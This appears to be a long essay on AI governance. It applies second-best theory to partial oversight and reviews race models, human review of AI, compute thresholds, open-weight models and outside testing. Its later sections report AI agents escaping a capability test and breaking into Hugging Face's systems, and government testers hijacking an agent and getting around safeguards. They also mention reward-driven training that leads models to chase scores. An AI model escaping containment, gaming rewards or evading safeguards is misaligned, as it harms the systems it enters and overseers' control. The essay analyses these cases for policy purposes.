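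Now suppose the value is 6x + 4z instead. Strictness and coverage contribute separately, and nothing moves elsewhere when rules tighten. At half coverage, full strictness scores 8 and half strictness scores 5, so the regime closer to the ideal is better. The ideal is still full strictness and full coverage, with a value of 10. Studying only the ideal would not reveal which function is correct, although the two functions imply opposite rankings at half coverage.

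The coverage at which full strictness becomes the best choice depends on how much harm displaced development does. If we halve that harm, by replacing the second 10 in the original function with a 5, full strictness is best once coverage reaches half. If we reduce it to 2, coverage of about 29% is enough. An advocate of strict rules can therefore accept the argument and still favour full strictness with partial coverage, on the grounds that few developers would leave or that those who left would do little damage. Whether either claim is true is a factual question, and a regime's resemblance to the ideal doesn't help to answer it.

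The example illustrates the lesson of the second-best theorem but isn't an instance of it. Lipsey and Lancaster's conditions describe an *interior* optimum, where a small change in either direction would bring no gain. The ideal here is a *corner solution*, because with full coverage, more strictness keeps adding value up to x = 1, where the scale ends. The obstacle is also a cap on coverage, which by Wiens's account doesn't trigger the theorem. The regulator should follow the same rule at every level of coverage, which is to tighten until further tightening stops helping. The resulting strictness depends on the coverage.

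### Thresholds

The discussion so far has assumed that small changes have small effects, but resemblance to the ideal can also mislead when a small change makes a large difference in value. Hammerton and Patra describe a saver whose adviser recommends putting $1,000 into a retirement fund because the government will match it, but who has only $900. If the government matches any contribution up to $1,000, putting in $900 is best. If it pays a single bonus for contributions of $1,000 or more, the saver gets nothing extra for $900 and would do better to spend the money on something else.

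Some international agreements have the same structure. Suppose a treaty on AI training runs takes effect once 30 countries have ratified it. A campaign that wins over 29 countries has come very close, but the treaty is still not in force. If the treaty instead bound each country as soon as it ratified, 29 ratifications would be worth nearly as much as 30. Campaigners can learn which case applies from the treaty's clause on entry into force, but not from how closely their position resembles success.

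### Careful approximation

Oba thinks philosophers have drawn too strong a conclusion from such examples, and distinguishes four warnings they might be giving about approximating an ideal. The very strong warning is that approximation never brings about the best attainable result, the strong warning is that it is likely to fail, the moderate warning is that it occasionally fails, and the weak warning is that it doesn't necessarily succeed. The theorem and the counterexamples support the weak warning. But Oba compares a mere possibility of failure to the possibility of an alien invasion, which nobody considers when making ordinary public policy. Critics such as Goodin and Wiens seem to intend at least the moderate warning, since they describe the threat as "firm" or "stiff".

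Oba argues that to support that warning, critics must show that failures are both prevalent (they happen reasonably often) and inescapable (they are hard to avoid or fix). Oba finds the usual examples weak on both counts. No wine lover would judge a blend by its colour, and Goodin's car buyer, if tempted by the silver Ford, needs only to remember that luxury matters more. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff gives a more political example. Ronald Dworkin's theory of equality holds people responsible for their choices against a background of fair shares, and Wolff warns that governments might adopt the responsibility without the fair shares and end up with something like Thatcherism. Oba replies that anyone who understood why Dworkin valued responsibility would avoid this.

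If education, health and employment affect one another, Oba advises policymakers to treat them as a single unit and compare options on the whole. This is part of what Oba calls *sophisticated approximation*. The reformer chooses features for which being closer to the ideal also means being better, and considers how features fit together as well as whether they are present. In Oba's example, Americans who want to copy Germany's system of giving workers a say in running companies should pay attention to workers' bargaining power and ignore German punctuality. The reformer moves towards the ideal in steps and learns from each one. A series of reforms can be worthwhile even if some of them fail, but the reformer may suspend the strategy when it looks likely to go badly wrong.

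Bundling works well in the strictness example. Suppose the regulator knows that strict rules drive development elsewhere when coverage is low, but not how much. A simple way to bundle the two features is to keep strictness equal to coverage. If both are t, the regime's value is 10t³, which rises all the way to the ideal. With coverage of 0.4, this policy scores 0.64, close to the best possible score of 0.67, while full strictness scores −2. The regulator can therefore get most of the benefit with only partial knowledge, namely which features interact. This answers Hammerton and Patra's worry that anyone who knew enough to rely on Superset would already know how good each option was and wouldn't need to think about resemblance.

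But the regulator needs that partial knowledge, and it comes from studying what strict rules do. The ideal alone doesn't supply it, as we saw with the function 6x + 4z. If that function were correct, keeping strictness down to match coverage would lose value for no reason. So Oba is right that a reformer can often escape the problem, but only by first learning about causes and effects.

Oba's demand for evidence of prevalence also puts the burden of proof on the critics. That is reasonable when a critic claims that approximation usually fails, but less so when an advocate argues that a particular regime is better *because* it is closer to the ideal. The advocate needs a reason to think that resemblance is a good guide in that case, and a lack of proof that it often fails isn't one. How often features interact in AI governance is an empirical question.

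Another difficulty is that Oba ignores the size of gains and losses in thinking that reforms will move in the right direction over time if the link between closeness and value is merely better than chance. Suppose seven out of ten steps towards an ideal gain 1 point each and the other three lose 5 each. Closeness is a correct guide 70% of the time, but the reformer ends up 8 points worse off. AI governance may well be like this, since many people who work on it fear a catastrophe from which nobody could recover. Oba's exception for steps that risk a major failure would help here, but to use it the reformer has to forecast the results of each step, as direct comparison requires.

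Oba also expects each reform to make the next one more valuable, because similar institutions reinforce one another. This is true in the bundled version of the strictness example, where raising t from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.61 points and raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 2.71. But adopting only one of the features is dangerous for the same reason, since each is worth less without the others.

Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, suggests that the best attainable state may always be the closest to the ideal if we measure closeness in basic goods, the things that matter in themselves. This holds if the basic goods contribute separately to overall value and more of each is always better. Schwarz may be right, but then "closest to the ideal" means little more than "having the highest total value". An advocate who measured regimes this way would be comparing them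 directly, and the ideal would only mark the top of the scale.

### When nobody knows which way to depart

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues for keeping the ideal's rules when policymakers don't know which way to adjust them. Suppose a policymaker knows that part of the economy falls short of the ideal, but not whether a tax elsewhere should go up or down in response. Ng assumes that each step away from the best setting does more harm than the one before, so a step in the wrong direction loses more than an equal step in the right direction gains. If both directions are equally likely to be right, the policymaker should leave the tax at its ideal setting. Similarly, a regulator of AI who couldn't tell whether partial coverage called for stricter or looser rules would keep the strictness of the ideal regime.

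Lipsey replies that policymakers start from existing policy, not the ideal setting, and that by Ng's reasoning they should leave that policy alone, whatever it is. A regulator with lax rules, unsure whether to tighten or loosen them, would have no reason to move to full strictness. Lipsey also rejects Ng's assumption about increasing harm. If it held everywhere, a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce a whole community's welfare to zero. But the harm must level off once people stop buying peanuts, and where it is levelling off, a small move in a random direction gains more on average than it loses. So ignorance doesn't generally favour either the ideal setting or the status quo. Lipsey recommends narrower questions, such as which of several schemes would cut pollution by a given amount at the lowest cost, because economists can answer them without working out the effects on everyone's welfare.

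### Departing further from the ideal

Estlund proposes a different use for an ideal. When one element of it is missing, we can ask what value we have lost and whether a further departure, which Estlund calls a *countervailing deviation*, would restore some of that value. For example, an ideal of free speech would seem to rule out limits on campaign spending. But if wealth is very unequal, rich people's spending may leave others with little political influence. A spending limit takes society further from the ideal in one respect, by reducing the amount of speech, but it may restore some of the political equality the ideal would have provided.

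The strictness example works the same way. The ideal has full strictness and full coverage. When coverage falls to half, the regime loses all 10 points of value. Relaxing the rules to half strictness moves the regime further from the ideal but recovers 1.25 points.

When one part of the ideal regime is unavailable, it is sometimes best to use more of another part than the ideal calls for. Suppose that inspections and rewards for whistleblowers both uncover dangerous projects, and that the ideal regime relies mainly on inspections. If a government refuses to admit inspectors, offering larger rewards than the ideal regime would may be the best substitute. It made sense to match strictness to coverage because strict rules do more good when coverage is high. Cutting rewards along with inspections would be a mistake, because each matters more when the other is missing.

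Oba doubts that countervailing deviation is a real alternative to approximation. Oba thinks the campaign spending limit is more simply understood as an attempt to approximate a different ideal, fair political influence. Where departing from the ideal does make sense, Oba treats it as a temporary tactic within a general strategy of moving towards the ideal.

We can redescribe many departures in this way. A regulator who relaxes the rules might say that the aim was always the least possible harm, and that half strictness comes closer to it. But the regulator could choose that description only after learning that full strictness would drive development elsewhere. The redescription replaces an observable feature, strictness, with the result we wanted from it. Anyone who still compared regimes by their features would have chosen the stricter one. Treating departures as temporary tactics has a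 similar problem, because coverage might stay at half for decades, and the looser rules would be right that whole time.

Countervailing deviation also requires studying causes and effects. An advocate needs to know what has been lost and whether the proposed departure would restore it, and a mistaken departure would leave the regime even worse. The advantage of this approach is that it gives advocates more options to consider. Someone who considers only steps towards the ideal would never think of relaxing the rules or offering whistleblowers more than the ideal regime would.

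### Five places to check an approximation argument

Hammerton and Patra's five points of failure can locate the fault in each of these cases, and an advocate can check them in order.

1. The list of relevant properties may be wrong. The host who blends the wines is comparing them by colour, when the guests care about taste. A list for AI regimes that included public ownership only because the ideal regime happened to have it would have the same fault.

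2. The facts about the options may be wrong. A law may apply to every developer on paper and reach only half of them in practice. In the strictness example, someone who went by the text of the law would expect full strictness to be worth 10, and it would be worth 0.

3. The comparison may be wrong. Hammerton and Patra locate the car buyer's mistake here, in treating the less luxurious Ford as closer to the ideal than the Mercedes. A year-old silver Jaguar would be a different matter if it were more luxurious than the Mercedes, since it would match or beat the Mercedes on every property.

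4. The ranking by resemblance may be wrong, because it assumes that each property adds value by itself. Pill A doesn't do so without pill B, and a $900 contribution doesn't if the bonus starts at $1,000. The argument for full strictness at half coverage also fails here, even if the advocate has chosen the right properties, has the facts right and has compared the regimes correctly.

5. The ranking by resemblance may be a poor guide to value. Stricter rules might improve every regime that adopted them and still reveal little about which of two regimes is better, if the competence of the people who enforce the rules matters much more.

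## Evidence on partial AI oversight

Oba asks critics of approximation to show that partial reforms fail reasonably often and that the failures are hard to avoid. For AI, the evidence comes from mathematical models of competition, experiments in which people check an AI's work, and a few years of laws and company practice. Many of the measures studied achieve little on their own, but that alone doesn't make resemblance to the ideal misleading. If outside audits are useless without a regulator to act on them, adding audits wastes some money but leaves the regime about as good as before. Ranking by resemblance goes badly wrong when the added feature does harm, as pill A does without pill B.

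### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which disaster can become more likely when everyone can see how far each AI project has got. An ideal regime would presumably provide this openness.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when μ is small, a team can win by choosing less safety. Armstrong and colleagues solve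 for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

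If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The leader can take precautions only up to the point where the runner-up would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. That point is s = Δ/e. A leader with a large margin can be perfectly safe, while one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability and the weaker teams take the bigger risks. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

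| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's abilities. But teams usually know something about their own, so a regulator's choice is closer to the one between the last two columns. Compared with keeping it private, publishing everyone's progress raises the danger in the second row and lowers it in the third, where the rivals are less hostile.

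Having fewer competing teams usually lowers the risk, but it can also raise it. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is 0.5, merging five teams into two lowers the risk from 72% to 56% when μ is 1, but raises it from 1.3% to 3% when μ is 5. The risk rises in the second case because only weak teams cut corners on safety when μ is high, and a weak team is more likely to win against one rival than against four.

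These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, equal enmity among all rivals and no regulator. The information in the model is about capability, so it gives no reason to hide whether a project follows its safety rules. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can undermine the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement. The advocate can conclude from the model only that openness about progress may backfire when nothing limits the race.

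Anthropic has made a related argument about its own secrets. In 2026 it let the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examine internal data and interview staff. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. The argument is convenient for Anthropic because the redactions also protect trade secrets, as McCandlish acknowledged. If it is nevertheless right, which it could be, the most transparent version of the report would not have been the safest.

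*Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, published in *Management Science*, models a developer with good intentions. It assumes that safe AGI is possible and that some funders would pay for it even at the expense of profit. In the model, the socially minded developer can't deter for-profit firms from building unrestricted AGI, because once they have released it, the developer can reduce its use only by competing with it, at a prohibitive cost. Adding one well-governed developer therefore makes the industry look more like the ideal but barely changes the harm from its competitors. The measure fails to help, which is a milder problem than making the harm worse.

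The same difficulty arises between countries. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that national standards are a promising way to govern how people use AI, but are less viable when countries race to develop it. They also find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. There are few cases of this kind, so the record is weak evidence about what is possible, but it suggests that advocates shouldn't assume one country's strict rules will lead others to adopt them.

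### People checking an AI's work

Almost any ideal form of oversight includes a competent person who can overrule the machine, and many governments already require one. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Green concluded that people are largely unable to perform the checks the policies expect. Green also argued that requiring human review can make officials more comfortable adopting an algorithm they should have rejected. If this happens often, the requirement does harm even when reviewers don't make any individual decision worse. Green supports the first claim with experiments, but the second is an inference about how agencies behave.

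In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) objects to the reasoning behind rules that require human review. An AI's unreliability doesn't show that a person would improve on it, so a case for human review has to compare the AI's decisions with and without that review. Zhang applies the same test to regulators. Evidence that companies handle risks badly doesn't show that a government agency, with less technical expertise, would handle them better.

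*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyses 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people, an AI and the two together did the same task. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, but 0.64 better than people alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

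A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules a tenth of its correct answers. If the AI gets 60 cases out of 100 right, the reviewer fixes 20 and spoils 6, which brings the total to 74. If the AI gets 90 right, the same reviewer fixes 5 and spoils 9, and the total falls to 86. In general, if the AI is right with probability a, the reviewer catches a share h of its mistakes and overrules a share f of its correct answers, review helps when

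(1 − a)h > af.

With h at 0.5 and f at 0.1, this reviewer is worth having only while the AI is right less than five-sixths of the time. As the AI improves, an unchanged rule requiring review can therefore go from useful to harmful.

That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they seldom are. If letting an AI's mistake through is 20 times as bad as wrongly overruling it, the same reviewer remains worthwhile until the AI is right about 99% of the time. Someone deciding whether an AI agent may alter a power grid's controls should therefore accept many unnecessary refusals. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected measure accuracy, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

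In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without help from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Physicians with help scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who worked without it, so the physicians who had access to it mostly failed to benefit from a more accurate tool.

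The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025) had much better results. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and it marked suspicious areas, but radiologists still made the diagnosis. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group. False alarms were about as common in both groups, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

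A human reviewer improves decisions when the reviewer is better than the AI at the cases under review, or knows something it doesn't, and has time to use that advantage. AI agents can make too many decisions for people to have that time. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once inside the company. Automated monitors examined over a billion of their decisions, more than any team of people could have read, and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. The figures don't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous ones the monitors missed, so they are better evidence that oversight is possible at this scale than that it works well.

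### Training-compute thresholds

Laws on advanced AI have to say which models they apply to, and most use the amount of computation used in training. According to Caputo (2025), this measure was attractive because training a bigger model took scarce chips and energy, so regulators could see who was doing it, and because scaling laws, the regular relationship between computation and performance, let them roughly predict how capable the model would be.

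Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's law set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

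Computation has since become a much poorer guide. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Unless California counts computation that Kaplan left out, most of that year's models from Anthropic, one of the three leading developers, fell below the state's threshold. Many were far below it, so some may also have fallen outside Europe's presumption.

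The gap matters for two of the five regimes. Members of the coalition project would need its approval only for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, more than ten times what most of the year's Claude models used. If AGI takes no more compute to train than those models did, a member could build it without approval. The halt treaty's ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, but this would also bring many more harmless projects under the rules.

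Developers may still publish safety information when a model falls below California's threshold. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and Anthropic publishes safety reports on small models as well as large ones. The threshold's main weakness is that a less careful developer with an equally efficient model could publish neither a framework nor a safety report.

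Changes in how developers train models are part of the explanation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that when European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of training computation. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than the model before it, although the earlier trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP.

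Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested another measure in November 2026. Developers would agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家, points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The index scores come from tests run under differing conditions, but those differences are unlikely to explain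 a gap of 12 points.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. This is the closest real counterpart to the hypothetical case in which strict rules drive work elsewhere, although here the work moves to another stage of training within the same company. Nobody has tried such a limit, and Kaplan works for a company it would bind. The shift is still plausible, and Pachocki's proposal to use other measurements alongside loss would make it harder to avoid the limit this way.

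Capabilities can also grow after training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe three sources of growth:

- **More computation per answer.** With a new method of combining its attempts, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini.
- **Better surrounding software.** Google's Big Sleep, a language model with tools for reading and debugging code, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw of the kind attackers exploit.
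- **Restricted assets.** A government could give a model classified data or equipment that its developer never had, so the developer couldn't have tested for the results.

Testing a model before release can therefore underestimate what people will later do with it. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, still want developers to test models, and would add rules for companies, cloud providers and the systems people build on top of a model.

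This evidence shows that coverage can shrink while the text of a law stays the same, but not that thresholds backfire. Kaplan attributes the smaller training runs to better algorithms, and there is no sign that developers shrank them to escape California's law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) already recommended a remedy, which is to use computation only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, update the threshold over time, and add other measures.

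A law can miss its target for reasons other than its threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the breach, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The weak law didn't prevent the breach, but it gave people a statute to amend afterwards.

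### Models that anyone can download

Rules for the leading companies also don't cover models that others can copy or build. Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work. Nobody can then recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures how far these open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed benchmark and counts the days between their releases. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the results in Japanese. The leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release.

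Other methods give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap of six to seven months in hacking, which worries regulators most. A British test also found Kimi K3 far behind the leading models in hacking, although it came close to them on popular benchmarks (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*).

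Strict rules about who may use American companies' models delay others from getting the same capabilities by roughly three to seven months. A few months can be valuable if software makers use them to fix flaws that the new model can find. Rules for the leading companies may cover nearly everyone with a new capability in its first month, but only a minority a year later. Strict rules would then do the most good early, and a regulator could relax a safeguard once an equivalent model was freely available.

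The lag is harder to interpret for rules that slow development itself, because followers may depend on leaders. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could mean that it learned from a stronger model's answers (distillation). If much of the catching up works this way, slowing the leaders would also slow the followers, and less development would escape the rules than a three-month lag implies.

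These models are also hard to run. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best model that fits on a single server trails the leading models by more than the headline gap. Most people would have to rent the computing power, so rules for cloud companies could cover users whom rules for developers miss. Governments can also regulate the developers of open models like any others. Open models' lag limits a regime only to the extent that its rules don't cover open models or don't apply abroad.

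### Outside testing, with and without the rest

The best evidence that a partial measure can work alone comes from government testers who could not block a release. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI (2025) says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that it fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, which led to further fixes. Anthropic (2025) says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government testers found a way around its safeguards, which led it to redesign them.

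The testers made the products safer without the licences, penalties or regulator with power to refuse permission that ideal oversight would include. Their success did depend on access. OpenAI gave the British testers unreleased versions of its safeguards and switched off some protections so that they could probe others. The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and a company has little reason to publicise a warning that it ignored. But the accounts describe specific flaws and repairs, which makes these cases stronger evidence than a general claim that testing helps.

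Voluntary action has gone beyond testing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research runs continued, so Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of progress. Rivals do not have to match the delay, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that only a law would make such steps standard across the industry.

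Testers who rely on a company's goodwill may hold back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Audits are therefore more useful when the auditor doesn't need the next contract. An audit by an auditor who holds back a little is probably still better than none, unless the public or the government treats a favourable report as a reason to stop looking, which is the effect Green fears from human reviewers.

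The July breach is a clearer case of harm. According to the newsletter article *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, OpenAI's agents broke out during a test of their capabilities for which the company had switched off safety systems. It had a reason to do so, since testers can only learn the worst a model can do by letting it try. Such tests are part of any serious oversight and are a good idea with secure containment, but this one lacked it and released the danger it was meant to measure.

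### How common the problem is

In nearly every case here, features of AI oversight depend on one another. Reviewers need skill and time, audits need access, thresholds need updating, and rules that cover only some developers need a way to deal with the others. Cases where adding a feature makes matters worse are less common. They are well documented when people overrule an AI that is better at the task than they are. The July breach is the one clear case outside the laboratory. Harm from openness in a race and from limits on pretraining has been predicted but not observed.

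This evidence supports Oba's moderate warning that approximation occasionally fails, and perhaps a slightly stronger claim, but it doesn't show that partial oversight usually backfires. The sample is also lopsided, because break-ins make the news while flaws that testers quietly repair often don't, and most recorded successes are companies' accounts of their own conduct. Nobody has compared similar countries with and without a given AI law, so any percentage for how often partial oversight backfires would be a guess.

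The evidence is more hopeful on Oba's other test, which is whether the failures are hard to avoid. Someone could have checked in advance whether the reviewer was better than the machine or whether the test environment was secure. Coverage is the exception, because even if an advocate foresees that open models and cheaper training will let developers escape a rule, one regulator can't fix that alone. The regimes under comparison also differ more in coverage than in almost anything else. Resemblance to the ideal regime is therefore a fair first guide when two regimes reach the same developers and one tests them more thoroughly, but a poor guide when the stricter regime reaches fewer developers.

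## Deciding which features of a regime matter

Outside testing and wide coverage are useful mainly because they help prevent harm. If everyone could be sure that a model was safe, nobody would need the tests. A vote on how governments use AI may be different, because some people would want one even if it never changed a decision. Before ranking the five regimes, an advocate has to work out which of their features matter mainly for their effects and which may also matter in themselves.

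To decide which features of a regime matter, the advocate first states their value commitments, then asks whether each feature matters in itself, as a means, or not at all, and finally chooses a rule for combining the values when they conflict.

The values used to rank regimes should be stated without naming a regime. For example, "nobody should hold unchecked power over other people" leaves open which regime does best, whereas anyone who starts from "a world body should oversee AI" has ranked the options before looking at them.

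### Ends, means and description

The advocate can classify a feature by imagining two regimes that differ only in that feature and have exactly the same results. If one regime still seems better, the feature is an *end*, something that matters in itself. If neither seems better, but adding the feature in actual conditions would bring about more of some end, it is a *means*. Any other feature, such as an agency's name, is *mere description*.

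Hammerton and Patra describe someone who wants to quit drinking. Experts advise this person to attend Alcoholics Anonymous, avoid alcoholic friends and throw out a whisky collection. These are all means to quitting, so a person who lost the taste for alcohol could keep the whisky.

Whether a feature is an end or a means determines what evidence the advocate needs. For an end, the advocate only needs to know how much of it a regime would provide. For a means, the advocate also needs evidence about what it would cause, and its effects can switch between good and bad. For example, a person's power to overrule an AI does good while that person is the better judge, but may do harm once that is no longer true.

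Some features of a regime can matter both for their effects and in themselves. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, list several reasons for letting citizens take part in political decisions. Participation brings in more information, makes decisions reflect more people's interests, and may be good in itself. A superintelligent AI might gather the information and predict people's preferences without asking them, which would leave only the last reason. They add that wanting to participate might even come to seem "quaint and perverse" if people's interventions only made the results worse. An advocate who lists participation as a feature should therefore say how much of its value would remain if an AI could provide the other benefits.

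Their other example is consent. They imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. People would still sign agreements, but signing would no longer protect them. Someone comparing regimes by observable features would find consent with or without a super-persuader.

### Rules for combining values

*Weights* give each value a set importance, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of another. The usual method adds the weighted scores, which assumes that the values contribute separately. That assumption is doubtful when one of the values is survival, because people have to be alive to benefit from fairness. Suppose regime A has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction and scores 0.5 for fairness, while regime B has a 50% chance and scores 0.95. Adding the two numbers puts B ahead, by 1.45 to 1.4. But if survival is worth 1 and fairness adds to that only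 in the futures where people survive, A is ahead, with 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 to B's 0.5 × 1.95 = 0.975.

*Minimum thresholds* rule out any regime that falls below a set level on any value. This suits people who think no amount of wealth could excuse, say, slavery. But thresholds don't rank the regimes that pass or the regimes that fail, and if every feasible regime falls short on some value, they rule out all of them.

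Under *strict priority*, the most important value decides the ranking and the others only break ties. If avoiding catastrophe has strict priority, a regime with a 10% risk of catastrophe ranks above one with a 10.1% risk, even if the riskier regime gives the whole world a say and the safer one gives a say to only a single general. Probabilities are hardly ever exactly equal, so the other values would almost never affect the ranking.

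Treating small differences in risk as ties can make a ranking circular. Suppose regimes A, B and C carry risks of 10%, 10.8% and 11.6%, and C gives people the most say and A the least. If a difference below one percentage point counts as a tie, B beats A because it gives people more say, and C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because its risk is 1.6 points lower. A fixed cut-off avoids this circularity. The advocate can rule out any regime with a risk above, for example, 12%, and use weights to rank the rest. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and it treats regimes just either side of it very differently, but the ranking is consistent.

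A cut-off also needs a fallback, because every feasible regime, including the status quo, may carry a risk above 12%. The advocate would still have to choose, and it would probably be sensible to give risk a very large weight.

### Sorting a published comparison

A published table compares six models of AGI development across 17 rows. The models are open global investment with one company, the same with several companies, the status quo, and projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, Intelsat and CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and run. The table has no column for halting development. Its compilers followed Bostrom's opinions where he had given them and used their own judgement elsewhere, so it probably favours his model, open global investment, a little.

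Suppose the advocate wants to avoid catastrophe, prevent domination and share benefits fairly. The rows then sort roughly as follows.

| Kind of row | Rows in the published table |
|---|---|
| Ends, or close to ends | Who gets a share of benefits and control; who controls the project; how much it concentrates power; its effect on international conflict |
| Means | Ability to enforce safety standards; difficulty of protecting secrets; adaptability; whether it discourages other projects; risk of government seizure; openness to investment; who taxes the profits |
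| Mere description | Whether it is private or public; whether it precludes other projects |
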